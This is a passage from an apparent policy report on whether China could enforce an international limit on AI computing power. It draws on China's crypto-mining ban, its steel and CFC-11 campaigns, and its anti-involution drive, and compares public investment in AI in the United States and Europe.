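MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would avoid negotiating limits. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with each country adopting whatever it finds useful for its own reasons. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, without either country making its restraint depend on the other's. They present their proposal as an alternative to McGuire's approach, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because McGuire also wants the first talks to be narrow and expects limits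 only later.

That approach suits safety testing, since a developer benefits from finding dangerous flaws whatever its competitors do. It doesn't suit a cap on compute, which would eventually require bargaining because neither government is likely to restrict its own data centers unless the other does the same. The exchanges could still prepare for that bargaining if experts worked out a common way to measure training runs or count chips.

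Beijing would probably be most interested in a bargain over export controls. Under an equal ceiling of 9,800 EFLOPS, China could add more than 7,000, and Washington could offer to let it buy some of the chips it would need in return for inspections. Fudan University's analysts expect the AI dialogue to focus on export controls and model governance. But McGuire wants the controls kept out of the talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading better chips for Chinese restraint. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

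Chips may also be a weaker offer than they were in 2024. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, so it might not give up much for permission to buy more. It might want advanced chipmaking equipment instead, which Washington would be even less willing to sell.

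## Whether Beijing can restrict an industry it has financed

If Beijing agreed to limit compute, it would have to stop projects that local officials had invited and state-owned companies had paid for. It would need to be willing to give the order and able to enforce it. Its record over the past decade shows fairly clearly that officials can close large, visible sites within months when the top leaders insist, but that small or disguised ones can survive for years. The record is a poorer guide to whether Beijing would give the order, because it mostly closed things it did not want.

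### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle trillions of times a second, and the first to solve it earns new bitcoins. Like a data center, a large mine has thousands of processors, heavy cooling and a big power connection. Private companies owned most Chinese mines. Local governments wanted investment and buyers for surplus power, so they offered these companies cheap electricity, land and tax breaks.

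By 2018, central officials were already discouraging bitcoin mining. Caixin's *China Clamps Down on Preferential Treatment for Bitcoin Mines* (2018) reported that a committee led by the central bank had told localities to "guide" miners out of the business through electricity prices, land policy, taxes and environmental rules. Localities also had to report regularly on the mines in their areas.

The city of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, did the opposite. Its Party secretary, Xiao Yi, backed a deal worth more than $1.6 billion with a local company and the German firm Genesis Mining to build "supercomputing" centers, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). The local company ran about 160,000 mining machines and used roughly 10% of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft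 documentary* (Yang, 2023) describes how Xiao hid the mining by having departments make up statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use, and how he pushed agencies to give the company more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support. The South China Morning Post reported that he also told the company to "put up a performance" for visiting inspectors.

A commercial dispute helped expose the scheme. The local company kept Genesis Mining's machines and the income from them, and the city government at first protected the company in court. Genesis Mining asked the German embassy for help, and the case reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics chips. The Block suggests that a Chinese customer might not have got that far.

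In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The bribes make the sentence weak evidence of how harshly Beijing would punish an official who had only protected a data center.

China cracked down on cryptocurrency mining in earnest in 2021. Inner Mongolia closed its mines by April to meet its energy targets (China Daily, *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2021). Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, dropped its lenient policy in June (Ye and Feng, *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*). In September the NDRC and ten other bodies issued a national notice banning new mines, power sales to miners and public funding for new projects. The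 notice also made the ban a criterion for grading local governments on energy saving (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021).

Mines that were still closing down had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia set its surcharge at 1 yuan, nearly three times what green electricity costs there now.

Cryptocurrency miners got no compensation when China banned mining. Planners told local officials to call in loans, and courts stopped enforcing mining contracts. One company sued for 5.3 million yuan because power cuts had stopped its machines, and the judge dismissed the claim. In February 2026 eight agencies renewed the ban and confirmed that the parties to such contracts bear their own losses, according to Liao, Xia and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun. Owners of AI data centers would have a stronger claim than miners did, because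 the government encouraged them to build.

### How much mining survived

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin computing power |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, before the national crackdown | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | About zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The first two figures come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), and the next three from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). Both use data from mining pools, online services that let miners combine their computing power. The 2025 figure is from a different tracker, Hashrate Index.

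Mining probably never stopped completely. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a single month. They think many miners kept working through July and August, using foreign proxy servers to hide their location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

The ban still had a large effect. The total speed of the Bitcoin network is better evidence of this because proxies can't distort it. That speed fell to about 57 EH/s (quintillion guesses per second) in late June 2021. It took until December to nearly recover, and most of the recovery came from miners who had moved abroad. The United States had overtaken China as the largest mining country by August.

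A falling share of mining can also hide growth in computing power. The Cambridge figures imply that covert Chinese mining rose from about 30 EH/s in September 2021 to about 40 EH/s in January 2022. By October 2025 the whole network exceeded 1,000 EH/s, so a 14% share was at least 140 EH/s. By then miners had much faster machines, which Chinese companies had remained free to make and sell. One of those companies, Canaan, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. A compute limit that did not restrict chip factories would have the same weakness.

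A source at a machine maker told Reuters that the rebound was partly due to cash-strapped local governments, which had built too many data centers, leaving a glut of power and computing capacity. An idle data center suits forbidden work because the building and power connection are already in place and the owner needs money.

### What investigators could find

Once officials started looking for banned crypto mining, they found some very small operations. In Jiangsu province they identified about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). That averages about 2.4 kilowatts per address, less than two H100s need with cooling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration only above 16 H100s, which draw about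 ten times as much power as the average address did.

Hidden AI chips would be harder to find than hidden cryptocurrency mines. Miners have to stay in contact with their pools, and investigators traced those connections. A developer can train a model for months on a cluster with no connection to the outside world.

About a fifth of the Jiangsu addresses belonged to public institutions. In neighboring Zhejiang, inspectors raided state-owned entities at random. They found 34 that had mined deliberately and 32 whose computers had been infected with mining software, and they penalized 48 people, according to Forkast. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that the NDRC made state-owned entities one of its main targets in November 2021. The state had the authority to stop this mining because it owned the entities, but ownership had not made senior officials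 aware of it.

Officials also wrote rules for data centers that could be adapted to a compute limit. Gansu barred cryptocurrency mining from the server rooms of the East Data West Computing program, according to Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers*. In 2022 Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told all data center operators in the city to check their sites and customers for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Shanghai could require a similar pledge for a training threshold, but its officials would then have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted ones.

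### Steel capacity after 2016

Steel is a better test of whether Beijing will restrict something it owns. State-owned companies made up nearly half the industry, and steel mattered to the whole economy. But China had far too much capacity. Its mills could make about 1.17 billion tons a year, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, while they produced 803.8 million tons in 2015, according to the Economic Times.

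In February 2016 the State Council ordered steel capacity cut by 100 to 150 million tons over five years, with closures of outdated mills and "zombie" companies, according to Steel Technology's *China details plan to combat steel overcapacity* (2016). Even the larger cut would have left about 1.02 billion tons of capacity, over 200 million tons more than mills produced in 2015. China could therefore have met the target without producing less steel.

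Earlier attempts had failed because local governments "fiercely defend their producers", according to BOFIT. This time Beijing set up a fund of 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) for workers who lost their jobs in steel and coal, according to IEA's *China’s coal and steel capacity cuts and worker re-employment*. By May 2016 the finance ministry had paid out 27.6 billion yuan, as TISCO (2016), a steel company's newspaper, reported. Provinces received more if they closed more capacity, had more workers to resettle or faced greater difficulties, and could earn a bonus for exceeding their targets.

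The fund was mainly for employees of state-owned companies, though Guizhou's rules for spending it also allowed payments to workers at other companies. It covered pensions, severance and unpaid wages. Shareholders got nothing from it directly, but the mills that survived benefited when prices rose.

The money seems to have helped. China closed 65 million tons of steel capacity in 2016 and resettled 700,000 steel and coal workers, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). The target for that year was 45 million tons. By the end of 2018, officials said the total had passed 150 million tons, two years ahead of schedule.

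A similar fund could cover the public losses from a compute freeze. Those losses come to 40 to 120 billion yuan in the illustrations of a freeze at the end of 2027. But data centers employ few people, so most of the money would go to owners and banks, who get less public sympathy than laid-off steelworkers.

### The illegal furnaces

Hundreds of small, mostly private companies made a cheap, low-quality steel known as *ditiaogang* by melting scrap in induction furnaces. The steel was already illegal, and much of it never appeared in official statistics. Late in 2016 the State Council sent investigators to Jiangsu and Hebei and punished officials there for tolerating illegal production. It then ordered all such furnaces to close by the end of June 2017. Officials said they had shut about 140 million tons of capacity at more than 700 companies.

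This is hard to reconcile with finance minister Lou Jiwei's statement to American officials a year earlier that Beijing could not impose hard quotas on steel because 52% of producers were private, as reported in SteelOrbis' *China to provide funds to resettle laid-off steel workers* (2016). Lou was answering complaints about cheap Chinese steel and had reason to stress the limits of Beijing's power. When the leadership wanted private furnaces closed, it closed them in about six months, and ownership affected which producers received help more than which had to comply.

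The order did not end the problem for good. The government's 2018 work plan, *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点*, called for cutting another 30 million tons of steel capacity and warned against the return of both the illegal furnaces and legal capacity that had supposedly closed.

Steel output rose, passing a billion tons in 2020, partly because legal mills replaced steel that nobody had counted. In the first eleven months of 2025, mills made 891.67 million tons, according to SteelOrbis (2025), 11% more than in all of 2015. That was 4% less than in the same period a year earlier, but the OECD found that Chinese demand fell by 6.9% in 2025 as the property slump continued, so weaker demand explains much of the decline. *Guiding Opinions on Promoting High-Quality Development of the Steel Industry*, a draft policy written after the campaign, calls the campaign's results notable but still lists overcapacity among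 the industry's problems.

Beijing also regulated the replacement of steel capacity, as a compute freeze would have to do for chips. National rules required a company in an environmentally sensitive region to close at least 1.25 tons of capacity for every ton it built. The company could not count illegal furnaces, or capacity that the government had already paid to close. A freeze would need the same rule on compensated capacity, or a city could take compensation for its idle chips and then sell the right to replace them.

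Enforcement was often for show. Fortune (2016) reported that during a six-month clean-up in Tangshan, the center of the steel industry, about 150 blast furnaces cut output only three times, for a couple of days each. The deepest cut came while foreign leaders were visiting.

The Development Research Center of the State Council (2016), a government think tank, listed rising steel prices among the obstacles to further cuts in steel capacity, since an owner has little reason to close a mill that has become profitable again. Beijing would face the same difficulty in restricting compute now that good chips are scarce.

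### The gas that scientists traced to eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China officially stopped in 2007, after a fund financed by rich countries had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC plants. The state had little at stake by then, and the later violators appear to have been mostly small private factories.

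Scientists detected the violation from abroad. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25%, after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

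A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol found the main source in 2019. Instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever the wind blew from eastern China. The team combined those readings with weather models and estimated that the region's emissions were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

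China's environment ministry began inspecting foam makers across the country in 2018 and shut illegal plants. Its inspectors found much less CFC-11 than the measurements implied, but emissions still fell quickly. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tons, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tons in 2019, which was about 10,000 tons below their 2014–2017 average and back to their level before the violations.

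Illegal production lasted about five years before anyone outside China reported it, and it collapsed within roughly a year of the first report. Local officials either had not noticed it or had not stopped it. Of the cases, this is the most encouraging for a treaty because Beijing enforced an international obligation against Chinese companies after foreigners caught them, though it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

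### The campaign against price wars

The fourth case is still under way and involves AI itself. The Politburo has launched a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for companies competing harder for shrinking returns. Guidance funds, local governments and private investors had put money into the same few industries. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and the price war that followed cut the cost of using them by more than 90%.

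Officials have told local governments not to duplicate one another's investments, tightened approvals for data centers and arranged a few mergers. Companies have signed pledges of self-discipline, and draft amendments to the Pricing Law would bar sales below cost. Wang finds that none of this has produced meaningful results yet. Developers have canceled some data center projects but plan hundreds more, and the recent rise in AI computing prices is due more to the chip shortage than to these measures.

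Wang writes that many observers doubt Beijing will put real force behind the campaign, because excess capacity lowers prices and spreads AI through the economy, which Beijing wants. If they are right, the campaign's failure would be little evidence that Beijing is unable to restrict the industry. It is also too early to judge, since the steel cuts succeeded only after several failed attempts.

Beijing may find it easier to stop paying for data centers than to forbid them. Subsidies helped create about 500 Chinese electric vehicle companies between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them closed after the government began phasing the subsidies out and competition intensified in 2020. But cutting funding for data centers would do little to restrain Alibaba or Tencent, which pay for their own.

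### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Strategic value to Beijing | State ownership | Ease of hiding | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Very low | Mostly private, with local support | Easy for small mines, hard for large ones | None needed at home, and miners could move abroad |
| Steel | High, but with a large surplus | Nearly half | Hard for big mills, easier for small furnaces | Other mills had spare capacity |
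| CFC-11 | Very low | Little | Easy on the ground, hard in the air | Legal foaming agents at a higher price |
| Duplicate investment | High for AI, mixed elsewhere | Large local role | Projects are public, but hidden subsidies are common | Officials can promote other industries |
| AI compute | Very high | About a tenth of AI capacity belongs to telecom companies, plus an unknown local share | Easy for small clusters, hard for very large ones | Better algorithms or chips abroad, both only partial |

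The comparison works best for hidden sites. In every industry, officials found large sites much more easily than small ones. This favors the looser treaty proposals, which mainly concern clusters of thousands of chips, over a draft that covers any cluster of more than 16.

State ownership matters less than one might expect. Beijing closed private mines and furnaces with little difficulty. It also made state-owned steel mills close capacity, but it spent heavily on their workers.

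The availability of substitutes matters more. A builder whose steel supplier closed could buy from another mill, and a foam maker could pay more for a legal gas. A Chinese developer who lost access to a large cluster would have few good alternatives, particularly now that the United States is restricting access to chips abroad. Better algorithms would help, but the developer's foreign competitors would have them too.

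The comparison fails mainly because Beijing did not consider any of the industries it successfully restricted decisive for national power. When China banned cryptocurrency mining, the United States became the largest mining country, and Beijing showed no sign of concern. It would be very concerned if the same happened with AI. Steel has military uses, but nobody in 2016 feared that China would run short of it. The only campaign that touches AI has had the weakest results, although a single unfinished case can't prove that AI's strategic value is the reason.

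Beijing also had its own reasons for each decision. It wanted to save energy, control financial risk, clean the air and make steel mills profitable. A compute limit would need a domestic reason of that kind, such as fear of losing control of AI, or officials would treat it as a favor to Washington.

### How a local government could undermine a limit

ControlAI's plan "A Narrow Path" would give each country an AI regulator with enough independence from politicians to stop training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies. China has no regulator like that. In November 2020, after Jack Ma criticized financial regulation, authorities halted the record share sale of his company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. They could stop almost any company that quickly, but only when the leadership wanted them to, and an AI regulator's power would likewise depend on its backing in the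 Party.

Much of the daily work would fall to provinces and cities, whose officials gain from investment and growth. Suppose that a treaty froze capacity, and that the leading AI company in a province wanted to add 5,000 chips. The province might regard that company as its champion, as Anhui does the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. Its officials could help in several ways, most of which have precedents:

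- They could register the chips as ordinary cloud servers or scientific equipment, much as Fuzhou passed off a mine as a supercomputing center.
- They could move the site's electricity use into another category, so that the power data matched the false description.
- They could leave the chips out of the reports that go to the national monitoring platform, or list them as replacements for old ones that were still running.
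- They could warn the company before an inspection, and have it run harmless work while visitors were there.
- If a customer or competitor complained, they could lean on the local court.

Besides renting computing power through shell companies, a developer could evade a training threshold by training several smaller models just below the limit and combining them later. This seldom works as well as training one large model, but the technique may improve. The developer's own safety board would probably not object, because such boards have little independence in China. The local regulator might overlook one late report and then find it harder to refuse the next request.

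Most of this could also happen in other countries, but China is unusual in that the same local government may own shares in the company, guarantee its loans, and appoint the officials who inspect it.

### What central inspection could do

Central inspectors have overcome this kind of resistance before. Under the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Their behavior changed after Beijing sent its own teams, which bypassed local officials. To enforce limits on compute, similar teams could make unannounced visits, as Zhejiang's did in 2021, and recommend punishments that affect careers.

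They would also need evidence from sources that local governments do not control. Chipmakers' sales records would show how many chips a company had received, and electricity data would show roughly how many it was running. Beijing's city government already monitors the power use of existing data centers and keeps a register of them. This system mainly covers sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough for about 380 H100s. Inspectors could use such a system to find clusters of the size that Miotti or Aguirre would prohibit, but it would miss most of the small ones that the draft by Scher and colleagues covers.

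Two companies owned by the central government run most of China's power grid, so inspectors could check a city's reports against the companies'. But the regional government owns the company that runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, so inspectors there would need their own meters. That grid serves Hohhot and Ulanqab, where some of the country's largest AI data centers are being built.

Inspection would have to be permanent. In May 2026, after years of campaigns against false statistics, the National Bureau of Statistics was still sending out inspection teams with the authority of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and the bureau's deputy head said violations persisted in some regions and fields (China Information News, 2026).

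A treaty could support these teams without singling out Chinese local officials by offering every country the same meters, software and training, and describing them as technical assistance. Foreign inspectors could work alongside Chinese ones, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do in China's civilian nuclear industry. The Chinese nuclear regulator is not independent of the Party either, but the arrangement depends more on technical competence and outside checks than on independence.

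None of this would help if the central government itself decided to cheat. Leaders who signed an agreement while China still needed foreign chips might change their minds once Chinese factories could make enough of their own. Other governments have abandoned treaties that no longer suited them, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea with the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later. Foreign governments would therefore want evidence they could gather without China's cooperation, like the air samples from Jeju. For compute, the closest equivalents are satellite images of large sites and records of foreign chipmaking equipment sold to China. These could help reveal a secret 100-megawatt data center, but not a few racks of chips in a university basement.

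## Comparison with American and European co-investment

American and European governments also put public money into AI, but little of it buys chips or data centers. The US government owns shares in a few companies and offers land, tax breaks and loans for power plants, while private firms pay for nearly all the computing power. If public investment makes a government less willing to accept a limit on compute, the effect should be weaker in the United States than in China. But many Americans own shares in AI companies through their retirement savings, and those companies have more ways to block a limit than Alibaba or China Mobile does.

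| | China | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | Private companies, state-owned telecom companies, state funds, local borrowing and state banks | Private companies' cash and borrowing, with public help for land, taxes and electricity | Private companies, plus public budgets for research computers |
| What the public owns | Most of the big telecom companies, shares in chipmakers, some local data centers | About a tenth of Intel, smaller stakes elsewhere, some of the land | Several supercomputers |
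| Who bears a loss | State owners, cities and private shareholders | Shareholders, pension savers, lenders, perhaps utility customers | Taxpayers for public machines, private owners for the rest |
| How investors influence policy | In private, before the leadership decides | Lobbying, campaign money and lawsuits | Lobbying, national governments and courts |
| How fast a government can reverse course | Months, if the top leaders insist | Quickly for its own loans and export rules, slowly for limits on private property | Usually years |

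### The federal stake in Intel

The largest federal holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of this came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. The government had already promised Intel this money without requiring shares in return.

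The shares give the government little formal control, since it has no seat on the board and must vote with the directors on most matters. It has a five-year right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract manufacturing business. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that about a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones under the military program.

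However, Washington can pressure a company without owning it. According to court documents first reported by WIRED and summarized in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's directors recorded that the proposed terms were unattractive, then approved the deal two days later. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign.

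Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the stake at about $61 billion when Intel's share price peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion on November 6. That $37 billion fall is about twice the maximum loss on existing assets that Chinese public bodies would face in the earlier illustration of a freeze at the end of 2027. It put Washington under little financial pressure, though a much smaller bad loan could cause a Chinese county more trouble. The shares were still worth 2.75 times their purchase price, and Roytburg points out that no federal budget document had recorded the gain.

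The Council on Foreign Relations tracker *Washington's Growing Portfolio* lists thirty federal deals involving ownership since January 2025, totaling $26.7 billion. Many are in minerals or energy, and some are not final. Stoll reports in *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* that by July 2026, seven companies in the AI supply chain, including the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, had signed only letters of intent.

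A stake in an AI developer would matter more for a compute limit. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a report relayed by Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, and a strict training threshold could reduce its value. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation. If so, a company would be creating a public stake to make the government more reluctant to restrict it.

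### Land, tax breaks and loans

The US Army plans to lease out land for data centers instead of building its own. According to The Washington Times (2026), in April 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,300 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,200 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for the buildings and for independent power and water supplies, and the Army would get part of the computing power in return for the land. The two sides had not yet settled the details. The Energy Department has also looked for companies to build AI data centers and power plants at two nuclear sites, according to RTO Insider's *DOE Loan Programs Office*.

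A freeze would cost the Army little money, but the Army could lose computing power it wants for weapons systems. The military could therefore oppose a limit without having invested anything.

By 2025, about three dozen U.S. states had exempted data center equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% tax, a company saves $60 million on $1 billion worth of chips, and saves again when it replaces them. Virginia gave up $928 million this way in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's auditors. To qualify, a company generally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs.

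The state would not lose this money under a freeze, because it had already agreed not to collect it. Virginia's counties and cities have more to lose, since they tax the buildings and equipment as property. The auditors found that data centers supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the five localities with the most established markets. These localities could keep taxing existing sites under a freeze, but a treaty that made owners switch off chips could leave their school budgets short.

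The largest federal sums are loans for electricity. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced $26.5 billion in loans to two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company, in Georgia and Alabama. According to Latitude Media, the Treasury lends the money and the department guarantees the loans, so taxpayers would bear the loss if the borrowers defaulted. The guarantee should save Southern's customers more than $300 million a year in interest, about 1.1% of the amount lent.

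The loans will help pay for power plants and transmission lines that serve homes and factories as well as data centers, so only part of the money supports AI. In October the department added $5.1 billion for Alliant Energy in Iowa and Wisconsin, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $5.1 Billion Loan to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026). Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear* puts the department's available lending authority at over $289 billion.

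### What American companies spend

Amazon plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Some of this will go to warehouses, rockets and sites abroad.

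Federal support is tiny compared with the five companies' spending. The Intel purchase equals about 1% of that spending for the year, and all thirty federal equity deals together equal 3%, even though they were spread over about a year and a half. The NSF, which funds American research, has a new $100 million program to give scientists better access to AI computing, but the five companies plan to spend nearly that much every hour.

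They also plan to spend about 40% more in 2026 alone than the $589 billion in total investment that China's NDRC expects in computing networks over five years. A freeze would therefore prevent far more investment in the United States than in China, and almost all of it would be private.

### How a limit would reach the American public

*China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, reports that ten technology companies with major AI businesses made up 34% of the value of all US-listed shares in June 2026. A worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market would have about $34,000 in those ten companies. If a limit cut the companies' value by a fifth, the worker would lose about $6,800.

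State and local government pension funds probably hold more than $1 trillion in American shares. If they own each company in proportion to its size, at least $340 billion of that is in the same ten companies, which is 14 times what the federal stake in Intel was worth in November. Taxpayers usually have to help cover a shortfall in these funds. American public bodies therefore have a large stake in AI, though they did not acquire it as part of any AI policy.

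It is hard to predict how much these shares would fall. *Wall Street Dismisses AI Slowdown Fears* (Prior, 2026) reports that chip shares dropped on September 14, 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down. An actual freeze would presumably do more damage to companies like Nvidia, which would lose most of their new orders.

The effect on Amazon or Alphabet is less clear. All of the five big spenders except Microsoft invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about this spending. A freeze would let the cloud companies keep the money they would have invested and charge more for scarce capacity, as it would let China Mobile do. But investors who bought the shares for their growth might still sell.

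More ordinary investors are now exposed to chipmakers, too. Intel's shares fell by 35% in July, but individuals put a record $12 billion into chip funds that month, Fortune (2026) reported. Lenders are also exposed, because technology companies increasingly borrow to build. Most of these lenders are private banks, insurers and bond funds, which Washington would have no automatic duty to rescue.

Utility customers could lose or gain from a freeze on new data centers. A utility that builds a gas plant for expected data centers usually recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If the data centers never open, state regulators have to decide whether to charge other customers more or make the utility's shareholders pay. Alabama's regulators have frozen rates through 2027 and Georgia's through 2028, out of concern that households would pay for data centers' grid connections, according to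 EUCI, an energy training company. But a freeze on new data centers would also reduce competition for electricity, which could keep bills down where power is scarce.

### Lobbying, elections and lawsuits

American AI companies already have some influence over limits on compute. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes leading firms arguing in Washington that export and investment restrictions cut the revenue they need to stay ahead. It finds that this lobbying reinforced the Trump administration's shift toward treating commercial success as a source of national power. The companies could use the same argument against a domestic cap on compute. Their lobbying is better evidence of investors influencing policy than anything known about Chinese telecom executives.

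AI companies and their investors can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for ways to coordinate a slowdown, while Nvidia has more reason to resist one because it sells most of the chips and has no frontier models of its own.

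Voters, however, may push against new data centers. Denning (2026), in *This $26.5 Billion Power Loan Is About Elections*, reads the Southern Company loans as an attempt to hold down electricity bills in a region that is full of data centers and includes Georgia, a swing state. At least 14 states have taken steps against rising rates. A politician in one of those states could support a freeze on new data centers because of electricity bills, without any view on the dangers of AI.

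Officials' personal investments are a further complication. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House says his assets are in a trust that his children manage, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

Investors can also go to court. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued Intel's board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, and a judge is due to hear the case on December 10. Whatever the outcome, the lawsuit has already made Intel's private notes public. A minority shareholder in China Mobile would have little hope of forcing such a disclosure.

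A lawsuit can also stop an American president. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. Xi would face no such obstacle if he ordered Alibaba to switch off a data center.

### Public computers in Europe

Europe has some of the clearest examples of public ownership. JUPITER, a supercomputer in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and runs both AI training and scientific simulations. The EU paid half of its roughly €500 million cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 similar chips.

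JUPITER's chips are each about as fast as an H100, so it has a capacity of roughly 24 EFLOPS, about a fifth of China Mobile's. It would exceed the cluster cap in Miotti's proposal, although European officials could comply by splitting it up. Because governments own the machine and researchers use it, complying would mean losing research time but hardly any revenue.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed going much further, with up to five "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each, paid for jointly by public and private investors. Clusters of that size would reach or exceed even Aguirre's higher cap. If Europe builds them, its governments will have a stronger reason to ask for a generous limit.

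### Whether China differs in kind

China differs most clearly in how much control the state has over the companies it funds. The Party picks the people who run China Mobile, while the US government can't choose any of Intel's directors. China's state-owned banks can also extend a struggling data center's loan when officials want them to, whereas an American bank would be more likely to seize the building.

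The five-year plan has no American equivalent. A new Chinese law requires ministries and local governments to follow the plan, and fiscal, monetary and industrial policy to be consistent with it, according to Jernite and colleagues. The State Council must propose any change, and the legislature must approve it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains no target for national computing capacity, so an American president could accept a cap without revising a target. In practice, the Party leadership could change China's target whenever it wanted, but doing so would be a public retreat.

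Local dependence on data centers is not unique to China. Some Virginia counties rely on them for a large part of their budgets. These counties don't own the sites or guarantee the loans, though, so they could lose tax revenue but would not be left with a data center's debts.

Private companies will probably supply at least half of China's investment in computing through 2030, so a large part of its AI industry looks more like America's than talk of a state-run system suggests. Western governments also depend on AI for growth, perhaps more than Beijing does. The five American companies' planned spending equals about 2.6% of US GDP, while the NDRC's forecast equals about 0.6% of China's GDP each year. Even if the Chinese figure is too low by half, the American economy has more to lose from a freeze.

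The stock market shows a similar difference. Jernite and colleagues add Intel, AMD, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic to the ten largest American companies and put the group's total value at about 38% of the value of US shares. A comparable group of Chinese companies, including ByteDance and DeepSeek, comes to roughly 23%. The Chinese group leaves out Huawei, which has no reliable valuation.

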